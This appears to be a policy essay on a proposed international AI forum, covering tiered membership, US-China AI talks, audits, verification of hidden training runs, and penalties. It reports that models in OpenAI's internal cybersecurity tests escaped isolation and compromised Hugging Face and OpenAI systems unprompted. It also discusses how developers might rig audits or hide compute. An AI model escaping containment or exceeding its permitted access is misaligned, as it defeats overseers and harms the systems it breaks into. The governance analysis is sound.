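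If a Canadian company sold its login to strangers, it would lose its certificate, but Canada would remain a member. The main risk is that developers would treat a company's address in a member country as proof of good conduct and stop monitoring its account. A country's membership should therefore only make its companies eligible for certificates.

If many of a country's companies fail their audits, that is evidence against its government too. One failure among 200 companies is probably due to ordinary dishonesty, but if 60 fail and the national regulator had approved all 60, the regulator is not doing its job. A forum would be wise to decide how many failures count against a government before it knows which country will reach that number.

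### One class of member or several

Equal membership is simple, and it avoids the resentment many countries feel about their lower rank under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the United States and Kenya would have the same duties, which would probably be too light for the United States or too heavy for Kenya.

Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, shows how looser tiers can attract members. Tanner and colleagues report that ten partners joined at its June 2026 summit, bringing the signatories of its declaration to 24. More than 12 affiliated countries also took part, and Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. Kazakhstan signed alongside Germany, so the US does not always require its partners to be democracies. The initiative is good evidence that tiers help recruit members, but because the declaration is not binding, it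 provides little evidence about whether they would accept audits.

An AI forum could base its tiers on what each country does. A country whose companies only use models would apply the user standards and get dependable access to ordinary models. A country that wanted early releases, or models with unusual hacking ability, would also have to pass security audits. Countries with frontier developers would have to regulate training and internal testing as well. Published tests for moving to a higher tier would keep the lower tiers from becoming permanent, though large customers would still lobby for exceptions.

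With tiers like these, China could take on some duties of a developer country, such as reporting incidents, without receiving American models.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Xi Jinping paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh among the results. The two governments agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to a communication channel for AI incidents.

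The White House published almost the same text with "super intelligence" in place of "AI". According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House also said both countries had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese list kept "AI". More seriously, Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into an American hospital, Beijing could use the channel to explain that it was an accident, but Washington would still not know whether the company had tested the agent properly.

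China's account of the talks was warmer. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi told Trump their countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Days later, China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips and rented computing power. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting the same day, Trump opposed global rules that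 he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump's two positions are compatible, because two governments can agree on limits between themselves while rejecting an international regulator. But together these positions leave little room for a forum like Altman's that includes China.

The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). A drone that chose a minor target by itself would break the first promise but not the second. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November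 2026) notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Neither side has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

The September agreement is the firmer of the two, because both governments published it in nearly matching words. It commits them to talk and to set up a way of warning each other. Neither government has publicly accepted a common test, an inspection or a limit on what its own companies may build. They have another chance to do so in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami. However, analysts told CNA (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026) that the new chip restrictions would test relations.

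### How China describes the danger

In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster, could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

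China's ambassador may choose his words at the United Nations to please foreign governments, but *Qiushi* is written largely for party officials, so its essay is better evidence that some of the leadership takes the danger seriously. Still, it is only an essay, and the government may fear falling behind the United States as much as it fears losing control of AI.

A law would be more convincing. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). Foreign assessors could compare such a law with their own, and under Trager and colleagues' plan they could even certify it. Other countries would care most about whether developers had to pass a safety test before publishing a model's weights. But Beijing might argue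 that a country with its own strict law needs no certificate from a US-led forum.

### Would China take access as a reward?

If the American agencies that accuse some Chinese companies of distillation are right, those companies want to use American models. But no American developer would knowingly certify a customer that planned to train a competing model, and ordinary use is worth much less to a country whose own models are a few months behind.

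The chip trade suggests how China might respond to an offer of ordinary use. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced AI chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese buyers had ordered few of them while they tried to build their own supply. He had a motive to play down the demand, and price or pressure from Beijing might partly explain the low orders. But a country that fears being cut off may prefer its own worse product to a better one that Washington can withdraw, which is the kind of deal Altman's forum would offer China.

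Washington seems no more likely to make the offer. Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said American laboratories needed to keep their lead. A president who guaranteed China access would be giving it to companies that his own security agencies accused by name in September.

If China joined anything, it would probably do so to get warnings about accidents and proof that American laboratories were observing the same limits. The agreement between two governments that Altman discussed in the autumn suits those aims better than his July forum does. That agreement could start with the incident channel and exist alongside a forum for other countries.

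### Countries without frontier developers

Most governments have no frontier laboratory to restrain. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the more than 1,500 written submissions the UN received before the Geneva dialogue, while most other groups put safety first. The governments' priority is understandable when 2.2 billion people are still offline. A finance minister might well ask why a poor country should pay to prevent the misuse of models that few of its citizens can use.

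Membership could give such a country dependable access, early warning of new attacks, training for its officials and some say in the rules. The UN panel traced the AI divide to differences in countries' access to AI and in their capacity to influence its development. If the panel is right, a guaranteed account with an American developer would solve only part of the problem.

The obligations would have to be modest. A country that only uses frontier models would need a law requiring companies to identify their users and keep records, a few officials to apply it, and access to competent auditors. It would not need to test the models itself. An existing banking or data-protection regulator could take on the work. Small countries could also share staff, as members of the East African Community do through their joint aviation safety agency.

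Someone would still have to pay for access. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked technology tycoons to support a $3 billion global fund for open access to AI, The Times of Israel reports. In Geneva he also called for "locked-in access" for developing countries. Taken literally, that would rule out conditional access, because a forum cannot use access as a reward if it has promised never to withdraw it.

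Some governments would rather not depend on the promise. At the G7 summit, Carney repeated his warning about dependence and said countries risked strategic mistakes if they did not learn from the recent disruptions, according to People Matters. Canada is one of Washington's closest allies, and countries with less influence there have more to fear. A health ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can also keep patients' records in the country and adapt the model to local languages, but it has to use an older model and fix security problems itself. For most countries, a "domestic" model will probably mean an adapted open-weight one, since training a competitive model from scratch costs far more.

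Governments can also do both. Brazil, a guest at Évian and a founder of China's AI cooperation organisation, might use certified American models in its hospitals and keep an open-weight model as a backup. If Brazil were cut off unfairly, it could fall back on the open-weight model. That would make joining the forum less risky, but it would also give Brazil less to lose by cheating.

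## Who would check compliance, and what would follow a breach?

A member with little to lose by cheating will comply only if it expects to be caught. The forum's inspectors would check four claims: that a developer tested its model as it said, that the safeguards it described are running, that it reported its incidents, and that nobody is training a large model in secret. Auditors can already help check the first three. Checking the fourth reliably will require equipment that engineers have not yet built or shown to work.

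### Tests, safeguards and incidents

A developer that reports a test result is claiming both that it ran the test and that the model it tested is the one customers get. An auditor can check the first claim by reading the logs and rerunning a sample of the tests. The second claim is harder to check, because a developer could submit a cautious version and sell a different one. Testing the public product through an ordinary account might expose the swap. But Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a dishonest developer might recognise the testers by their questions or internet addresses and rig what they see.

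Even an honest audit result goes out of date, because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. It proposes that each finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when those no longer hold, and that a major release or a serious incident also prompt a new review.

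An auditor checking a safeguard has to see it working everywhere the model runs, including inside the company. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models that attacked Hugging Face were in internal cybersecurity evaluations, with reduced safeguards so that staff could see the full risk. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, though nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. An auditor who looked only at OpenAI's public products that week could have found every safeguard working. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover internal use, information security and how a company makes safety decisions.

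An auditor checking whether companies report incidents has to look for incidents that went unreported. Several jurisdictions already require incident reports, yet GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* found that the public learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies themselves and the companies their agents had broken into. Californian officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

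Lowering the threshold requires agreeing on what counts as an incident, which can take years. The Institute for Security and Technology says the United States still has no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident under a cybersecurity law that Congress passed in 2022. GovAI would include near misses and any incident during training, evaluation or internal use. OpenAI seems to agree at least in part, since one of its officials told Axios that international standards should cover incidents in test settings and in the real world (Curi, 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*).

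GovAI also wants rules on which data developers must keep, and more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something. If a hospital could trace an intruding agent to its developer, the developer could not hide the incident by staying silent. An incident that harms nobody outside the company can come to light only through the company's own records or staff who choose to report it. A whistleblower programme is the best check on those cases, and the forum could set one up immediately.

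### Finding a hidden training run

Most verification research concerns large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as the use of thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. In their method, inspectors establish how much computing a country's chips could have done, check that each declared job matched its owner's description, and look for computing power that was not used by the declared jobs.

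Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips at full power for 90 days, which makes 900,000 chip-days. If the declared jobs add up to 700,000, the owner would have to account for the other 200,000, which is enough to run about 2,200 chips for the whole period. But if the inspectors' estimate of the total could be wrong by 5%, they could miss 45,000 chip-days, or 500 chips running throughout. That is too little for a frontier training run but enough for a smaller project.

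The sums cover only data centres that inspectors know about. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, a 2024 paper, lists ten ways to detect violations and groups them by how much cooperation they need. A country can look for undeclared sites alone, using images of buildings and their heat, signs of heavy electricity use, and tips from insiders. Satellite images may reveal a data centre, but not what it is computing. Other methods need the suspected country to admit inspectors or accept special hardware.

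Someone who wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden data centres, a determined government will hide a data centre. Three independent checks on the same weak point, each with a 30% chance of exposing the breach, would together have about a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³). Independence is hard to achieve, because a conspiracy small and loyal enough to produce no whistleblowers will probably also get through interviews.

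Baker and colleagues propose six such layers, three that rely on hardware and three that rely on people.

| Layer | How it would expose a violation | What it can miss | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The chip keeps traces of what it ran, for confidential analysis | Tampering by a chip supplier that the other side does not trust | Some features are common, but technical problems remain |
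| Network taps | A device vetted by both sides reads traffic between chips and compares it with the declared job | Work disguised as a permitted job | Needs development |
| Power meters and other sensors | Electricity use does not match the declared work | Jobs small enough to fit within the margin of error | Needs development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report what they have seen | A small, loyal group | Yes |
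| Interviews with staff | Their accounts contradict one another | People who lie well | Largely |
| National intelligence | Spies, hacking or intercepted messages reveal the project | Whatever the agencies fail to find, or prefer not to disclose | Already in use |

Some researchers expect that states could eventually verify compliance with considerable confidence, but that cheats could probably get round the hardware layers of verification until much more research is done. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They judge that rules on what data centres compute could not be verified at the time, but could be after governments have made a serious effort for five years. This is fairly encouraging because they assumed difficult conditions, in which developers could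 spread training across many small sites and algorithms would improve quickly.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspection of data centres can often make up for verification technology that does not yet exist. Inspectors could count the chips, check the power supply and question the staff. A government that wanted to cooperate could use these inspections to show convincingly that it was complying, and refusing entry would itself be suspicious.

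Harack and colleagues treat deals that give another country access to AI systems as a separate category. States can already largely verify such deals, as they have long done with nuclear technology, provided the supplier can tolerate the remaining risk of misuse. Altman wanted his forum both to supply customers and to restrain laboratories. The forum could start checking customers within months, but it would need years before it could prove that no laboratory or government was hiding a large training run.

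### Protecting secrets during an inspection

Giving inspectors more access increases the risk that they could reveal a laboratory's methods or, in a data centre that also serves the army, information about the army. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that a scheme suitable for traffic statistics may be impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula.

When the parties are on reasonably good terms, ordinary precautions can do much to protect sensitive information during an audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, at the company's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public would get a shortened report, while the board and sometimes the regulator would get the full one. Trager and colleagues would leave company inspections to national regulators, but other countries would then have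 to trust those regulators.

Rival governments need something stronger, and Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build, inspect and guard together. It would work roughly as follows:

1. While a developer trains a model, its equipment produces a cryptographic commitment to the code and data. This is a short string that reveals nothing about them but would not match if anyone changed them later.
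2. The developer gives the string to the inspectors and keeps the files.
3. Later, it loads the files into the neutral data centre, which checks that they match the string.
4. The inspectors' tests, which may also be secret, run on the files there.
5. Only the results leave the building, for instance that the training used less computing power than the limit.

A developer could defeat this scheme by leaving part of its work out of the commitment, so inspectors would also have to examine and continuously monitor the hardware that produces it. One version uses confidential computing, a feature of some leading AI chips that keeps data hidden even while the chip works on it. Harack and colleagues think this version could spread quickly, but they list its resistance to highly sophisticated attacks as a research priority. The other version puts new verification devices in the network. Simple devices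 might take only months to design and install, whereas new features inside the chips would take several years to become common. Nobody yet knows what either version would cost to install on a large scale.

Military computing is the hardest part to check. Harack and colleagues expect that detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons would be difficult to verify even after five years of work. They advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment so that inspectors can visit the data centres without seeing the equipment. If the forum simply exempted military sites, a government could hide a secret training run in one. Inspectors might at least count the chips going into an exempt site, which would limit how much computing could be done there.

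### Auditors and who pays them

A laboratory that chooses and pays its own auditor can switch to a more lenient one the next year. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and would standardise contracts so that companies could not shop around for favourable terms. They would also impose a waiting period on people moving between AI companies and audit firms. They recommend an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees accounting firms, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

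Waiting periods would be awkward in such a small field. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), examines how California should check what developers disclose under its law. By the time it was published, one member of the writing group had moved to Anthropic and another to the California Office of Emergency Services, while an outside adviser had joined OpenAI. These moves were not improper, but a strict waiting period would have kept some of the few qualified people idle.

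Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called for independent verification in place of self-reporting. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) describes this as the demand the industry has most consistently resisted. OpenAI has since been more accommodating, asking Congress in September for common protocols for independent assessment and backing Californian bills on independent evaluation and auditor standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

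An audit's reliability depends on what the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice and depends heavily on information from the company. The second, their near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more private information and has them examine the company as a whole. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. A certificate issued today would therefore mean that a competent outsider had found no violation, but a company could still obtain one by skilfully deceiving the auditor.

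The forum would probably need different auditors for developers and for their customers. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with so few frontier laboratories, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private auditors. An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would place independent examiners inside the laboratories, modeled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. Resident examiners would notice more than examiners who visit once a year, but they might grow too sympathetic to the laboratory, so the forum should rotate them.

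There could be thousands of certified customers, too many for government staff to check, so private firms would have to do most of the auditing. The forum could charge every certified customer a fee and assign the auditors itself. An auditor that found problems would then not risk losing the client.

### A hidden incident, from discovery to restoration

Suppose thieves obtain a former employee's login at the hospital software company. Over one weekend they send 40,000 requests through the company's account, some of them to plan a break-in at an insurer. On Monday the company notices, cancels the login and deletes the weekend's records. It has 72 hours to report the theft, but it fears losing contracts and does not report it.

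Four months later, an auditor compares the company's session records with the developer's bills. The bills show 42,000 requests that weekend, and the records for the surrounding weeks suggest that 2,000 would be normal. This comparison is possible because the developer hosts the model and keeps its own records, which the company cannot alter. Altman's design includes regular audits, but he did not say who would appoint the auditors or whether developers would have to give auditors access to their records.

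The company can now respond. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. Two weeks might be enough. The company replies that its engineers thought the traffic was a capacity test and that the records were deleted in a routine clean-up. The auditor finds no such test in the engineers' schedule, and no other weekend's records are missing. The rules also required the company to keep session records for six months, so deleting them was a breach whatever they contained, and the auditor can establish it without reconstructing what the thieves did.

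Someone other than the auditor should decide the penalty for a breach, because companies would otherwise treat the auditor as a prosecutor. Baker and colleagues also keep verification separate from enforcement, as nuclear inspectors do. The company's own regulator knows the local hospitals, but it may want to protect a local employer or its own reputation. The developer could act within minutes, but it might go easy on a large customer and cut off a small one to save trouble. A panel of three experts from other member countries would be fairer than either. Altman's proposed forum would include government representatives and independent experts who could sit on such a panel, but he did not say who would decide or by what vote.

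The panel should punish the company much more heavily for the concealment than for the stolen login. Suppose the company would lose 10 through extra supervision if it reported the theft promptly, and 100 if an auditor discovered that it had concealed the theft, and that the chance of discovery is 30%. It would then lose 30 on average by concealing the theft, so it would do better to report. If the forum also punished companies for being robbed, so that the company lost 40 by reporting, it would do better to keep quiet. GovAI proposes trying out "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect developers that report early and candidly, and the forum could extend them to customers.

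Access could then shrink in stages. The company might first lose early access to new models and have to send the auditor its records every week. If it had not repaired its login controls within two months, it would get no new models and face a daily limit on requests. After six months, or a second concealment, it would lose its certificate, with 90 days' notice so that the hospitals could find another supplier. If the thieves were still using the account, the developer should close that login at once without waiting for the panel, because this would be a safety measure and not a punishment.

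Only developers can apply these limits, and the limits would work only if all developers applied them. If OpenAI capped the company's requests while Google offered it a new account, the company would face little more than the inconvenience of switching. Altman did not say whether every developer would be required to apply the limits.

The company might accept the facts and still appeal against the penalty. People who took no part in the first decision should hear the appeal, preferably within a month. The early restrictions could stay in force during the appeal because they do little damage, but the panel should not withdraw the certificate until it is over. Altman proposed no appeal, and the right to correct factual errors does not let a company challenge an excessive penalty. An appeal would be much harder to hold fairly if the evidence came from an intelligence agency that refused to show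 it to the company. The forum could let judges with security clearance examine such evidence, or use it only as a reason to send in an auditor.

The conditions for restoring access also need to be published. GovAI recommends that after a serious incident developers make a plan to fix the failure, someone check that they have carried it out, and the rest of the industry be told what went wrong. The hospital company could follow the same steps. A different auditor would try cancelled logins, check that staff knew how to report a theft, and compare three months of records with the developer's bills. If the company passed every check, it would get its access back automatically. Anthropic's customers had no such assurance when they lost Fable 5 in June. Altman did not say how a customer would regain access.

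### When the offender is too important to cut off

None of these stages would work against the United States. If the US government ordered American developers to cut off a certified country that had broken no rule, the forum could declare the order a breach, but the developers would still have to obey it. Other members could fine developers operating in their markets, but this would punish the companies for obeying a lawful order and might make them leave.

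A promise made in advance would probably help more. Congress could require 90 days' notice before the government cut off a certified customer, except in an emergency, and let the customer challenge the order in an American court. A later Congress could repeal the law, and a president could declare too many emergencies, but customers would at least be able to go to court. The forum should also avoid putting all its equipment in the United States. Harack and colleagues note that the location of crucial verification hardware affects how governments judge the chance that one of them will withdraw.

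A leading developer, which has its own models, would be only slightly easier to punish. Cutting off its service would hurt customers who had done nothing wrong. The forum could instead refuse to approve the developer's next model for use by certified companies. Existing services would continue, but the developer would lose sales to its competitors until it complied. This would threaten a company that depends on foreign customers, as long as another developer offered a comparable model.

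The threat would be much weaker if the developer had hidden a training run for a model meant only for its own research. Then the forum would need the developer's government to stop the work, seize the records or impose a fine large enough to matter. If that government wanted the model for itself, the breach would become a dispute between states, and Altman did not describe how the forum would settle one.

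A third difficult case is a country whose hospitals and utilities run on frontier models, and whose government protects a criminal group that uses certified accounts to attack foreign banks. Cutting off all access would harm patients long before it harmed the criminals. It would be safer to let the country keep its current models but deny it new ones. However, developers retire old models, so the forum would need them to commit to keeping those models running for perhaps a year.

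The forum could also exempt essential services from any cut-off and place them under supervision. Hospitals and water companies would give the developer a list of named users, and an outside auditor would receive their records directly. The government would lose its vote in the forum and its early access to new models, and companies outside the exempt services would face the ordinary stages. This would protect the public but weaken the deterrent, because the government would keep the services it needs most. Members should agree on the list of essential services before any breach occurs, because companies across the country will want to be added once a case begins.

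## Who has the right to set the rules?

A forum that could withdraw models from a country would have power over millions of people who never voted for it. Even if its audits were accurate and its penalties worked, those people could fairly ask what gave it the right to set the rules.

### A standard of legitimacy

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, proposed a way to judge bodies like the World Trade Organization (WTO) that make rules across borders. They call an institution legitimate if it has the right to rule, which includes rewarding those who follow its rules. Altman's forum would reward members in this way. If it were legitimate, a member would have a reason to follow even a rule it disliked. Buchanan and Keohane set a lower standard than justice, because people disagree about what justice requires and the world needs working institutions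 to make progress towards it.

The paper rejects three simpler tests of who has the right to set the rules. The consent of states is not enough, since a dictator cannot pass on authority he does not have. The consent of democracies counts for more, but a weak democracy that would suffer badly by staying out has hardly consented freely, and voters in a strong one may ignore the interests of foreigners. Giving everyone in the world an equal say would require elections, courts and a free press on a global scale, which do not exist.

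Their own standard first requires the ongoing consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights. The institution must also not persistently violate basic human rights, such as the rights to physical security and subsistence. It must provide a comparative benefit, meaning something people could not otherwise get, and its claim weakens if a feasible alternative would do much better. Finally, it must act with integrity, which the International Monetary Fund (IMF) failed to do in the 1990s when it relaxed its lending conditions for countries with rich and powerful patrons.

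Accountability is the most demanding requirement for an institution that sets rules. Outsiders need standards to judge the institution by, information about what it does, and a way to penalize it when it fails. They must also be able to challenge the accountability arrangement itself. The World Bank, for example, has long been accountable to its biggest donors, which does little for people in the countries that borrow from it.

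Most of these conditions are matters of degree. An institution that falls short on one may still be legitimate if the alternative is bad enough and it can correct the fault. In the case of AI, a flawed forum would have a strong claim to obedience if it prevented a catastrophe, but not if it mainly issued software licences.

### One government in control

People can use frontier models for almost any kind of work, so a government that decides who gets them gains influence over matters unrelated to safety. For example, American officials in a dispute over beef tariffs could hint that the other country's next safety certificate might be late.

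European governments were worried about this before Altman published his article. Euronews' *IA : Bruxelles met en garde Washington sur les restrictions visant Anthropic* (2026) reported a warning from Brussels two days after the June order against foreign users of Anthropic's newest models. Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) reported that by the G7 summit, the order had confirmed European fears and strengthened the case for building AI at home.

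At Évian, French President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but criticised the order as a "strictly nationalist" reaction. SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI* reports that he pleaded with the United States not to keep the best AI to itself. He warned that American AI companies could lose value if they abruptly cut off access, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down.

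Macron said that democracies wanted to keep advanced AI away from authoritarian regimes. *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that he led talks on supplying the best models through "trusted partners", a scheme Euronext describes as a way to give other countries access to advanced American models. Despite his complaint, he seems to have accepted conditions in principle but wanted France to be able to meet them. A country outside the G7 could make the same complaint about a list of trusted partners that the G7 drew up.

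Defenders of a US-led forum can reply that the United States already has this power and used it in June without any forum. Buchanan and Keohane argue more generally that weak states have less to fear from a powerful state inside an institution than from the same state acting alone. A forum that required the United States to give notice and reasons would leave its allies better off, even if an American chaired it.

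The reply fails if the United States accepts no limits on its own decisions. In his article, Altman did not propose requiring it to warn anyone before cutting off access or to give the customer a hearing. Without such duties, the forum would lend international approval to American decisions without restraining them, and other members would find it harder to object.

### Developers and their rivals

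Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler, who made the idea famous in 1971, pointed out that the American airline regulator had not approved a new major airline since it was created in 1938. AI regulators would be especially vulnerable to capture because most of the people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that build them.

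Relying on a company's own experts can also be dangerous. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people, and Congress tightened the rules on such delegation in 2020.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, called the AI companies' proposal at Évian "obviously self-serving" in his commentary for Brookings. Companies want one set of rules because differing national laws would split the world market, and Amodei had urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". Wheeler accepted this as a legitimate business concern, but he feared that governments would settle for technical standards, which would solve the companies' problem and let governments appear to be acting.

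Wheeler therefore wanted standards for how the companies behave towards those who depend on them. A developer might have to let independent software makers connect to its models, give them access to computing power, and submit to audits of its conduct. He advised the G7 to accept the companies' offer on two conditions. Governments and civil society must take part in writing the standards, with governments overseeing the process, and the standards must be enforceable. Meeting only the second condition would be risky. If the big developers wrote the rules and governments enforced them, smaller rivals would be worse off than under a voluntary code, which they could ignore.

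Aidan Gomez, who runs the rival Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times reports that he agreed AI needs guardrails but disputed "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect. He also objected to leaving safety to a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley", according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026).

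France's finance minister said that calls by Anthropic and OpenAI for slower development protected American dominance (The Business Index's *France's Finance Minister Accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of AI Protectionism* (2026)). Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, used the word "cartel" (Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026)).

Cohere and France, which has its own developer in Mistral, both have commercial reasons to say this. Whether they are right depends on who would have to slow down, because the leaders would stay in front if every developer had to slow down equally, but their rivals could catch up if only the leaders had to.

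OpenAI says the rules should bind only the leading developers. Lehane wrote in September that the law should exempt start-ups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier, and should not entrench incumbents. He argued that because frontier laboratories now largely set their own rules for managing risk, public standards and independent checks would reduce their power. He also said that safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name", because most open models compete on cost, control and speed of response rather than at the frontier. Altman told the Security Council that standards should support developers of both open and closed models. He added that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Stanciuc.

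These are good answers to the charge that OpenAI wants to burden small developers, but they are less convincing about small customers, whom the July plan would also audit. If an audit cost $50,000, a software company with sales of $1 million would spend 5% of its revenue on it, while one with sales of $1 billion would spend 0.005%. Without a sliding scale of fees, certification would favour large companies even if nobody intended it to.

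The promise about open models will also be hard to keep. A forum might reasonably require every approved model to have a way of cutting off users who misuse it, but no open-weight model could meet that requirement. The rule would be defensible for models that could help someone make a biological weapon, but applying it to all models would leave the market to companies that sell access from their own servers, including OpenAI.

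### People cut off for their government's choices

If a government refused to join, patients, pupils and small businesses would lose out. They could vote for a different policy in a democracy, but would have no way to change the decision under a dictatorship. Altman seems to contradict himself on this point in his article. He wrote that "everyone on Earth should benefit from this technology" and decide for themselves how to use it, as SiliconANGLE quotes him, but he promised the technology only to countries and companies that follow the rules.

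The forum would not necessarily owe everyone a model. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", or assuming that an institution must provide something just because it can and nobody else does. A forum with limited money might reasonably train regulators in member countries first. If it did only that, people elsewhere would be no worse off than before.

Stopping a sale is different from declining to help. If a developer already serves schools in a country and the forum makes it stop, the forum takes something away from both the developer and the schools, so it needs a reason connected with danger. A model's ability to break into banks would be such a reason. The forum would have no such reason to stop the sale of a model that helps children with fractions, unless the same model could also break into banks and the developer had no reliable way to separate the uses.

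Security tools are the hardest case, since a model that finds flaws in a hospital's software can help people either fix or exploit them. The forum could withhold the model from non-members but send them the fixes. This would make their hospitals safer, though they would still depend on members to look for the flaws.

Open-weight models would reduce the harm of losing ordinary services, at least where people have the chips to run them. But a forum that defended exclusion by pointing to those models would also be admitting that its penalty was weak. Exclusion is hardest to justify in places with no good substitute, because it does the most harm there.

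### Countries without bargaining power

Workers in countries with no frontier laboratory and few paying customers may lose their jobs to AI developed elsewhere. These countries have little leverage over a forum that sets safety standards, so they would probably have to accept or reject its rules as written.

A country's decision to join Altman's forum would be weak evidence of consent if refusing meant losing the best models. Poor countries faced a similar choice in the Uruguay Round of trade talks, which ended in 1994. The United States and Europe planned to leave the old trade agreement once the WTO replaced it, so poor countries that rejected the new package, which included strict patent rules, would have lost their guaranteed terms in the two biggest markets. They signed, but Buchanan and Keohane cite research that describes their consent as merely nominal because the alternatives were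 so unattractive.

One defence of setting rules without universal consent rests on their results. Lefkowitz (2016) argues in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of the good they do, even if they are neither democratic nor the product of free and fair agreement. A rule that stopped a laboratory from losing control of a model would protect Kenyans as well as Americans, and waiting for everyone to consent could leave both unprotected.

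A small group of founding countries could reasonably write rules against shared disasters quickly, such as a duty to report an escaped model. The case for letting them decide who pays for audits or who gets a new model first is much weaker, because those rules divide costs and benefits between countries. The founders could leave those rules until more countries had joined.

The United Nations lets such countries speak but gives them little power. Tanner and colleagues report that more than one participant in a July policy meeting saw the UN dialogue in Geneva as the first real opportunity for Global South governments to shape AI governance. But the dialogue's mandate provides for only one more session. China's AI cooperation organisation may help these countries more, even if they never use it, because a country with an alternative can ask the forum for better terms.

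### Designs that might answer the objections

| Design | Objection it answers best | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Votes that need a majority of both suppliers and users | American control; rules imposed on weaker countries | Washington may refuse to be outvoted |
| Seats for civil society | Capture by developers | Many groups take money from those companies |
| Published drafts and reasons | Capture; arbitrary cut-offs | Some evidence has to stay secret |
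| Independent appeal | American control | A powerful member can starve the court of judges |
| Guaranteed basic access | Harm to excluded populations | Less reason for governments to join |
| Expiry dates | Consent that a country can no longer take back | Less certainty for customers |

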